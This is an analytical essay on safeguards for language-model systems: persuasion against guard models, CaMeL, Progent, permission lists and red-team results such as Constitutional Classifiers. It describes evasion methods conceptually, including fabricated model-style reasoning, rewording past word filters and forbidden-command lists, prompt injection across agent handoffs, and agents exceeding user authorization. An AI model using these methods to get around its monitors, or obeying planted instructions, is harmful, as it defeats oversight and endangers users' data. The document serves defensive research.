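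All 14 judges raised their scores under some of the techniques, but the increases were small. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B gave wrong solutions from one collection an average score of 3.57, which rose to 3.63 when the solutions cited an expert. Combining two techniques had a larger effect, of at most 10.6%. A shift of this size would change a guard's verdict only if its score were already close to the threshold. However, an average can hide a few large changes, and an attacker needs only one of these to get past a guard.

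Persuasion can also backfire. In the scores Hwang and colleagues report, GPT-4o rated persuasive solutions lower than plain ones in 28 of 42 combinations of technique and maths collection. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered scores on all six collections, while appeals to reciprocity, which mentioned the effort behind the solution, raised them on five. A guard could likewise learn to treat attempts at persuasion as a warning sign, but it would then also penalize honest people who explain themselves.

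False statements of fact appear more effective than a persuasive tone. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) examined models that decide whether a web agent has completed its task. The researchers rewrote the agent's explanations in 800 recorded runs without changing its actions or screenshots. Confident wording made the judges report success on failed tasks 5 to 10 percentage points more often. False claims of progress added 20 to 30 points for two of the judges, even though they could see screenshots that didn't support the claims. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the explanations cut the increase from 27 points to 18.

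These judges were grading work, while a guard decides whether text is harmful and is usually trained to do so. Few studies directly test persuasion on guards. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), adding Llama Guard 3 to four main models reduced the success rate of an argument-based attack from 36–76% to 12–36%. These figures don't show whether the guard would have stopped more attacks if the attacker had left out the arguments.

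The harmful prompts that Young presented as research or company business don't fill this gap, because they have no matching versions without the justification. A direct test would score each harmful request alone, with an argument, and with neutral text of the same length, keeping the request's wording the same in all three. Karne found that guards miss many requests when the wording becomes less blunt, and a persuasive version often softens the request as well as arguing for it. If the request's wording changed, a researcher could mistake the effect of softer wording for the effect of the argument.

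Persuasion can also produce answers that a guard has trouble recognizing as harmful. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) used invented evidence to push main models towards prejudiced or manipulative views. Systems with external classifiers resisted only partly, and most attacks got through even the most robust one, GPT-5.4. In a separate check of 30 answers, people labelled 76.7% unsafe, while Llama Guard labelled 56.7% unsafe. The guard may have missed subtle harm, rather than the arguments having changed its judgement.

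### Whether reasoning helps a guard

A guard that writes out its reasoning could flag a claim as unsupported, or it could use the claim to justify a wrong verdict. Persuasive words can also change the score of a plain classifier, which doesn't write out any reasoning. If "authorized" appeared mostly in harmless training examples, for instance, the word might make a harmful request score as safer.

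Two studies offer indirect evidence that reasoning helps guards resist persuasion. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compared guards trained from the same base model on the same data. Those that reasoned did better, especially on harder tests, but the study didn't test persuasion separately. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that language models were harder to persuade when instructed to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims, but it didn't test guards.

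By contrast, when Hwang and colleagues asked one of their judges to reason step by step, persuasion tended to inflate its scores more, because the judge often repeated the persuasive language in its justification. Telling the same judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. The reasoning models in Wharton's second study sometimes identified flattery in their reasoning, but praise still raised compliance overall.

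None of these studies compared a reasoning guard with a plain one on the same requests, with and without arguments, so there is too little evidence to say which is harder to persuade.

### Claims that text cannot settle

Even a guard that reasons perfectly can't verify a claim of authority from the conversation alone. Suppose 100 customers tell the shop, in identical words, that a manager has approved a $900 refund, and 90 of them are telling the truth. The guard receives the same text each time, so it computes the same score. It must either pass them all, including the 10 false claims, or block them all, including the 90 true ones.

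More training doesn't help, because the true and false claims have the same wording. The guard can learn only how often such claims were true in its training data, and that share changes once people discover that the claim works. If another 200 customers make the claim falsely, a guard that accepts it will pass 210 false claims along with the same 90 true ones.

Asking for more details doesn't verify a claim of permission, because a customer can invent a manager's name or an approval number as easily as the approval itself. In the Talos logs, an assistant questioned an attacker about the targets of a supposed stress test, accepted the answers and built the tool. Telling true claims from false ones requires information that the customer doesn't control, such as a staff record or a verified login.

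### Sounding like a trusted source

Some attackers write in the style of a source the model trusts, without explicitly claiming authority. A language model receives its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text, with tags that mark where each part comes from. Developers train the model to give some sources more authority than others, but this protects the system only if the model uses the tags to tell the sources apart.

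Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely heavily on style, rather than tags, to identify where text comes from. They trained linear probes to detect which source a model's internal activity assigned to a piece of text. Each training passage appeared with every kind of tag, so the probes couldn't learn to use its wording. The researchers then tested a conversation that included a model's own reasoning. The average probability the probe assigned to this text being reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags wrongly marked it as the user's words.

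Ye and colleagues exploited the same confusion in an attack that added to harmful requests fabricated text imitating a model's reasoning. The six models they tested complied about 60% of the time, compared with at most 4% under ordinary attacks. When another language model rewrote the fabricated text to keep its argument but remove the style typical of model reasoning, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

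The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. The models apparently complied because they treated the text as their own conclusions, so a study that varied only the arguments would not have revealed the cause.

Guards may have a similar weakness. Llama Guard, for example, reads its policy and the user's message as one text, and might give the message more weight if it sounds like part of the policy. This remains a hypothesis, because Ye and colleagues tested main models and agents, not guards. If it is correct, rewriting messages in a neutral style before the guard reads them could help, though the rewriting model would still have to read the original.

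### Judging the action without the explanation

A more direct countermeasure is to prevent the judge from seeing the argument. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its coding agent, which otherwise asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that makes most of these decisions instead. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode had become the default by August.

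The guard reads the user's messages and the actions that the agent proposes. Software removes all of the agent's explanations, so the guard never reads a claim by the agent that a deletion is safe or that the user has implicitly agreed to it. The software also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of web pages and files, where an outsider could have planted instructions. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown website, the guard can block the transfer without having read the instruction.

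When Anthropic let the guard also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the guard became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic suspects that the shorter record without them was easier to read and gave the agent less opportunity to influence the guard through its framing. A version that read only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

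Withholding this material prevents the guard from checking where the agent got its information. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the guard can't determine whether the agent found the job number in a search result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against planted instructions.

The guard is a cascade, like Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is told to lean towards blocking. The second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged.

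| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning stage greatly reduced false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. This doesn't show that reasoning makes a guard easier to persuade, because the second stage of a cascade can only add to the misses, and this one lacks the instruction to lean towards blocking. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

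In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard correctly classified the action as dangerous but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to prevent such errors by changing the guard's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Removing the agent's arguments doesn't prevent these errors either, because they come from how the guard interprets the user's words.

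A user's consent can also be misrepresented when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives the task as though a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorized. Anthropic therefore also runs the guard at the handoff, when the guard can still compare the task with what the user actually asked for.

This design assumes that the user is entitled to give permission and that the agent might exceed it. In the Talos cases, the user was the attacker. If a user falsely claims to own a server, removing the agent's explanations leaves that claim in place, and a guard that relies on the user for authorization might accept it. Anthropic built auto mode mainly to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, so its results don't show how well it would resist a dishonest user.

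A chat guard can't ignore the user's messages altogether, because they contain the request. An operator could have the guard check only the main model's answer, but it would then be worse at detecting coded answers, and the answer might still repeat the user's argument. A separate model could first reduce each message to the request alone, but it would still process the argument, which could lead it to describe the request as less harmful than it is.

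The shop could instead use ordinary code to give its guard only the order number, the amount and the customer's previous refunds. A sad story would then not affect the guard's decision. But if the shop allows exceptions for hardship, the guard couldn't apply them, and customers with a good reason would get the same verdict as those who made one up.

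## Rule-based boundaries under the same pressures

If the shop decides refunds by order number, amount and past payments alone, a few lines of ordinary code can make the decision without a guard model. Rules written in code come in two kinds. **Text rules** check wording, such as a list of banned words or a pattern that matches card numbers. **Action rules** check what the system is about to do: which tools it may call, how much it may spend, which files and websites it may reach, and where it may send a piece of data.

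### Rules about text

Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) defines a guardrail, at its simplest, as any function that returns a yes-or-no decision about some text. One of its examples checks only whether the text is longer than 100 characters. Simple text rules run almost instantly and give the same result for the same text every time, and an operator can see exactly why they blocked something. Persuasion also has no effect on them, so a rule that blocks every message containing "refund" does so whether the customer pleads, threatens or claims to be the manager.

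If the same customer writes "I want my money back", the rule doesn't block the message. A guard model may recognize the new wording because its training covered similar requests, but a word list catches only the words on it. If the shop adds "money back" to the list, the rule also blocks questions about the shop's money-back guarantee.

Escalation gets past a word list just as easily. Each message can use only words too ordinary to ban, as in "Please do the same for my other order," so checking the whole conversation against the list wouldn't help.

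Text rules work better when the forbidden text has a fixed form. A payment card number has a known range of lengths and a last digit that code can check against the others, so a pattern can catch most card numbers in an answer. A user can still get past the pattern by having the main model spell out the digits as words.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Detailed measurements of this weakness come from coding agents, which run commands on a computer. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual safeguard as three lists. The software blocks commands on a forbidden list, runs those on a permitted list, and sends everything else to the user or a judge model for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the forbidden list takes precedence in Claude Code.

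Chen and Lin collected about 1,700 forbidden lists from public software projects. For each list, a language model inferred which operations it was meant to block and proposed other commands with the same effect. Software then ran those commands in an isolated test environment and compared its state before and after to confirm that the effect was the same. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they targeted. The test covered only file operations, such as reading, copying and deleting.

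A list of forbidden commands behaves like a text rule, though it looks like an action rule, because it matches how a command is written rather than what it does. Many commands can do the same harm, so repairing a list would take an average of 217 additional commands.

Even rule lists written by professionals have gaps. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and the judge model must review these even if the user's own list permits them. Chen and Lin found that the built-in list omitted a standard utility that is mostly used for something else but can also run arbitrary code, and they reported this to Anthropic. They say such gaps arise because the people who write these lists don't know the more obscure commands, and because they deliberately leave out multi-purpose ones that the agent needs for legitimate work. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe forbidden-command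 patterns as "guardrails against accidents".

A permitted list blocks every command it doesn't include. If a necessary command is left out, the task fails and the user notices, whereas a dangerous command left off a forbidden list runs, perhaps without anyone noticing. A task also needs far fewer commands than an attacker could misuse, and a permitted list doesn't become less safe when someone installs new software. Its weakness is that permitting a multi-purpose command by name for one use may permit all its other uses. With a short permitted list, users also have to review more requests, and they already approve nearly all of them.

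A stronger approach is to restrict what a command can do, however it is written. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, Claude Code checks its permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the operating system limits which files a command, and any program it starts, can read or change. An attacker who finds a different command for reading a password file therefore faces the same restriction. Anthropic describes a similar network limit that lets commands reach only approved domains. However, according to the Vermont guide, these limits don't cover Claude Code's built-in file reader, which needs its own permission rule, and users can widen some of them.

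### From one refund to ten

The shop's refund limit is an action rule, so neither rewording nor persuasion gets a $900 refund past it. Ten separate refunds of $450 all pass, however, and cost the shop $4,500. To stop this, the code needs a cumulative limit:

allow the refund if (refunds already paid on this order) + (new refund) ≤ $500

The first $450 goes through. A second would bring the total to $900, so the code blocks it, though the customer can still get another $50.

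The choice of what to total matters as much as the limit. Customers can get around a per-session or per-account limit by starting a new session or account, but not a per-order limit, because each order has a single record. A person with ten orders could still collect ten refunds, so the shop might add a daily limit across all orders. The total also has to include store credit if the assistant can issue it. The code has to reserve the money before paying it out, or two simultaneous requests could both be checked against the old total and approved.

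Permissions can carry this kind of memory more generally. In *TraceGrant* (2026), each proposed action must serve an unfinished part of the task and fit within a remaining budget, and the action then counts against that budget.

These limits hold only if the code checks every relevant detail of an action. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a gap in a rule that checked where an agent was sending things. The rule's programmers had listed the fields to check under singular names such as "recipient", but the email tool used "recipients" and had separate fields for copies, so the rule skipped them. Like a forbidden list, the rule covered only what its programmers had thought to write down. Blocking any call that contains an unfamiliar field would be safer but would break more tasks.

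Action rules also leave room for persuasion within the limit. A $500 refund cap limits the loss, but a customer with a moving story and no valid claim can still persuade the assistant to refund $500.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Spending limits restrict how much an agent does, while other action rules restrict where its data may flow. These data rules mainly defend against **prompt injection**, in which an outsider attacks an honest user's agent by planting instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read.

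The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on a two-model design by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
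2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. The privileged model never receives its text.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and its output must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source. Tags can also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before the reminder goes out, code checks the rule for sending email. If the recipient is on the user's trusted list, the interpreter sends it. If not, it can ask the user.

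The email might also contain a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox. The privileged model never reads it, and the quarantined model can't forward anything. But a planted instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this flaw, and CaMeL's tags and rules deal with it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a step. If the plan is to book a hotel when its rating is above 4, an attacker who inflates the rating can cause a bad booking, but can't make the agent email the user's passport details. This holds however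 the outside text is worded and whatever it argues, because the model that makes the plan never reads it.

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user is trustworthy. When a customer chats with the shop's assistant, the customer is the user, so the privileged model would plan whatever the customer asked for. CaMeL would help the shop only if the assistant took its instructions from an employee or a fixed program and treated the customer's message as untrusted data.

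The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. To prevent this, the researchers passed instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five main models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels.

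*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's rules check one tool call at a time, and adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. The software maps the program's possible steps and checks them against requirements such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without the incident team's approval". If a path breaks a requirement, the software reports it and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. This catches missing or misordered steps, but checks that depend on actual values, such as the sum of all refunds, still have to happen while the program runs.

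### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, which combines planted instructions with 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat workspace and travel service. CaMeL originally completed 77% of these tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on industrial maintenance agents that is unrelated to the conversation monitor *Conf-Guard*.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later test, compares tasks completed with and without protection, using 57 of the 97 tasks. It also compares action rules with PIGuard and ProtectAI, two guard models that scan incoming text for planted instructions. A language model rewrote each planted instruction for up to six rounds, with feedback only on whether each attempt had succeeded. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini as the main model. Progent, in the last row, is a system of tool permissions.

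| Protection | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |

PIGuard lost its perfect score when the attacks were rewritten, but rewriting made no difference to CaMeL and almost none to Progent. In one successful attack on PIGuard, the rewritten text contained no command and looked like part of a bill. However, CaMeL also lowered task completion across the five main models in the test, from between 63% and 90% without protection to between 26% and 53%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which used all 97 tasks, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the harmless tasks. Progent completed 59 and let at least 20 attacks through.

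Differences in setup may explain much of the gap between these figures and the original 77%. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has information about the output's format, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of that format to every tool. The data rules also affect how many tasks CaMeL completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its rules on. The paper's own system completed about twice as many, roughly the same as CaMeL with its rules off.

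Some tasks conflict with CaMeL's design. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the plan depends on the list, which CaMeL doesn't let the privileged model read. Guard models are also weakest on tasks like this. Against PIGuard, rewritten attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 17.3% where the user specified everything, although the 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases.

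Open-ended work also makes planning harder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

CaMeL also takes more time and computation. In *ToolFence* (2026), a task took 81.7 seconds on average with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without protection. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL.

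CaMeL appears to reduce usefulness less as main models improve. On a separate set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models may also need less protection. In the same researchers' attack test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They warn that these attacks were fixed, and that other researchers have used adaptive attacks to break every leading model they tested. For a model that already resists every attack in the benchmark, CaMeL can only help against attacks outside it.

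### Progent: permissions that can only shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each of its tool calls against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, such as "send chat messages only to Alice". Ordinary code does the checking and blocks any call that no rule permits.

No fixed set of permissions suits every task, so a language model writes rules for each one and updates them as the agent gathers information. Suppose Alice asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first rules permit only a search for that email. The list includes a summary of recent emails in Alice's chat account, which requires more tools, so the model proposes wider rules. Once the agent has looked up Alice's account name, the model narrows the chat rule to that name. If one of the emails contains a planted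 instruction to forward the inbox, that instruction might lead the model to propose a rule that permits it.

Progent therefore checks each proposal with a solver, a program that can decide whether a logical statement holds for every possible input. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* permit, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A rule change is a narrowing if every call the new rules permit was already permitted. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If the shop's rule permits refunds under $500 on any order, changing it to "under $300 on order 1182" is a narrowing. Changing it to "under $600 on order 1182" is an expansion, even though it covers a single order, because it would allow a $550 refund, which the old rule did not.

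On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the main model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while largely preserving the agent's usefulness. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every expansion automatically, so the 1.0% measures how well the model wrote rules, not the added effect of the solver's check. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed a decision.

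Much of Progent's usefulness comes from its fine-grained conditions. A cruder defence, which removes whole tools that a task seems not to need, stopped every attack in *The Same Zero* but cut task completion from 86.6% to 25.0%.

Progent's usefulness did not carry over to less predictable work. On a benchmark of coding, shopping and everyday tasks, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini completed 46.7% of tasks without protection and 6.7% with Progent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 36.7% to 1.7%.

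Newer systems differ in where they place the check. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the core of the operating system decides which functions an agent may call, so even an agent that takes over its own software can't call any others. The researchers granted each agent exactly the functions used in the benchmark's reference solution. They describe this as what a careful person writing the permissions would grant, but in real use that person would have no reference solution to copy.

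### When a model writes or interprets the rules

One objection is that these systems only move the problem, because someone who can't get past the code by persuasion may still persuade the model that writes or applies its rules. How true this is depends on what that model reads and when.

A model that writes the rules before reading any outside text is safe from planted instructions, but a dishonest user can still influence it. *Trident* (2026) limits the damage with an outer policy that an administrator writes in advance. In its example, the policy lets the agent pay at most $5,000, and only to vendors on file. A model then writes narrower rules for each task. Approval can widen those rules, but never beyond the outer policy, so a user who persuades the model can't get it to do anything the administrator hadn't already permitted.

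A model that changes the rules during a task is more exposed to attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because hostile text in a tool's results could lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver in Progent's later revision prevents the model from loosening them unnoticed, but somebody still has to refuse the change. If that person approves nearly everything, the attacker only needs to produce a request that looks routine.

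The risk is greatest when a model interprets the rules at the moment of decision. *NOMOS* (2026) names several systems that extract rules from written policies but still use a language model to apply them. Such a model is effectively a guard model with a more detailed policy. Ma and colleagues tested DRIFT, which combines permissions with a model that judges whether text conflicts with the user's task. Rewriting the attacks raised their success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both rates stayed low but more than doubled, which is consistent with part of the defence depending on wording.

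Persuasion can still work when people write every rule and code applies it, if the assistant supplies the information the rule depends on. Suppose the shop permits refunds of $900 for goods damaged in delivery and $500 for anything else, and the assistant fills in the reason. A customer then only has to persuade the assistant to choose "damaged in delivery", and the code will correctly apply the rule to a false entry. To prevent this, the reason would have to come from a source the customer can't influence, such as the courier's damage report.

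### What code cannot test

Suppose a user asks a main model to explain a chemical reaction. The model answers without calling a tool, so an action rule has nothing to check. A text rule could search the answer for the names of controlled chemicals, but those names also appear in school textbooks, safety sheets and news reports, and a dangerous answer could leave them out. Whether the explanation is harmful depends on how specific it is, how much it adds to what the reader could already do, and what the rest of the conversation is about, and nobody has a fixed test for these in code.

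The designers of action rules acknowledge this limit. *NOMOS* turns written policies into checked code, but excludes policies about what a system may say. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that affect only an agent's written answers. The limit also applies to the content of a permitted action. Code can check whether an email is going to a colleague on the approved list, but not whether the message is a threat.

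Code can still control who gets an answer. A company could answer detailed laboratory questions only for accounts it has verified as belonging to research institutions, and no rewording or argument would get an unverified user past that check. But the check depends only on the account, so it would admit a verified chemist who intends harm and turn away an unverified student with a harmless purpose.

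## Testing against attackers who adapt, and the limits of any filter

Code can't determine whether an explanation is dangerous, so companies leave that to guard models. The main evidence that a guard model works is a record of attacks that failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how the attackers worked, how long they tried and what counted as success.

### Fixed attacks, human attackers and automated search

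A fixed set of attacks is most useful for comparing versions of a system. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing on the new model to check that old weaknesses had not returned. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't predict how often a new attack will fail. The figures also measure the main model's refusals, not a guard model's verdicts.

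The largest recent comparison of whole systems also used fixed attacks, which did not change in response to a model's answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the nonprofit FAR.AI on commercial models with their companies' safeguards in place. The team combined 67 jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

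| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that these costs measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

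Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about 0.3% of all possible attacks could still work. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The automatic graders also missed 23.6% of the successes that human checkers found, so the counts in the table are probably too low. If the graders missed successes equally often for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly. In biology, the graders missed 33% of successes, which would have capped every score at about 67% if the misses were even, but the team still counted ten universal jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3.

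Human testers, called red teamers, can work out why an attempt failed and try something different. They cost far more than a fixed test set, and their results depend on who takes part and how much they earn for succeeding. Automated attackers that adapt can make many more attempts than people, but they need some sign of whether each attempt worked, and they may be detected from their traffic.

*AI Security Leaderboard* left adaptive attacks for a later edition, partly because of their cost. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack, including adaptive ones, on 7,826 harmful requests. Three judging models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks and nearly always resisted fixed disguises. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for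 either model. The two results are compatible, because an attack can succeed on some requests without working on three quarters of those in a field, as a universal jailbreak must.

### How repeated attempts add up

If an attacker's tries are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% chance per try, that is 63% after 100 tries and just over 95% after 300. For the shop's refund limit, *p* is zero if the code works as intended, so a single $900 refund fails no matter how many times the attacker tries.

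Repeated tries against a guard model are rarely independent. A guard normally gives the same text the same score, so resending an identical message doesn't help unless the main model's answer varies. An average can also hide large differences between requests. Suppose 1% of requests always get through and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred tries at one randomly chosen request still have only a 1% chance of getting it through.

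Real results fall between these extremes. In Anthropic's 2025 test of its prototype, Sharma and colleagues counted four successful jailbreak reports for the hardest of ten questions and more than 30 for the easiest. A single average success rate would overstate how well persistence works on the hardest question and understate it on the easiest.

An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises from one try to the next. An operator can keep *k* small by closing accounts after repeated blocked attempts. If the limit is ten, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has only a 9.6% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, but may be able to open another one.

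An attacker's chances can also shrink with each step, when a dangerous project needs many correct answers. In an illustrative model, Sharma and colleagues give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the steps aren't independent, because a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which remove the protection from every step.

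### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about attacks on its guards than most companies have. The success criterion changed from test to test:

| Test | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 estimated hours | One jailbreak answers all ten questions with at least half an unguarded model's detail | None |
| 2025 automated test | 10,000 generated prompts | One answer covers at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including two harmful ones | 86% without classifiers, 4.4% with them |
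| February 2025 public challenge | About 3,700 hours | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to all eight questions | One |
| 2026 production system | About 1,700 estimated hours | One jailbreak answers all eight questions with at least half an unguarded model's detail | None |

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. The team's central estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours, and "over 3,000" is the low end of its range. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

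The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A guard that blocks so much will stop many attacks whether or not it identifies them as attacks, so this test provides little evidence of what a usable guard could withstand.

Most of the strongest reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got very long answers that scored points through length. When the team replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave a qualifying answer to only about 16%. Trained refusals lowered this to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers made a large difference, but most of these attempts would have failed without them.

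In the automated test, by contrast, 86% of attacks succeeded against a model protected only by its trained refusals. This test had a less strict standard for success, and the team had already discarded prompts that didn't work on an unguarded model. With an improved pair of classifiers, the rate fell to 4.4%, and no single way of transforming the requests got answers to all ten questions. The 4.4% may be somewhat too low, because the team set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks from its own collection as its limits on false alarms allowed.

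Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 attacking a version of the system focused on chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, because the second required feeding the model parts of one answer. The classifiers had stopped more than 95% of generated attacks, but people who could keep adjusting their approach got past them in less than a week.

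The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses they found.

An earlier two-stage version of the 2026 system had no linear probe. Paid testers sent that version 569,000 queries and found five high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None was universal, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. So even when one group of testers finds no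 universal jailbreak, a better-equipped group may find one.

The final production system faced about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions even at half detail. Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system, but the number of weaknesses is small. At the earlier version's failure rate, testers would have found 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time.

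Disguising a question to get past a guard can also make the answer worse. When the team applied two kinds of disguise to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker might receive an answer that a grader counts as harmful but that contains errors a beginner couldn't detect. However, the large gap between the two results suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

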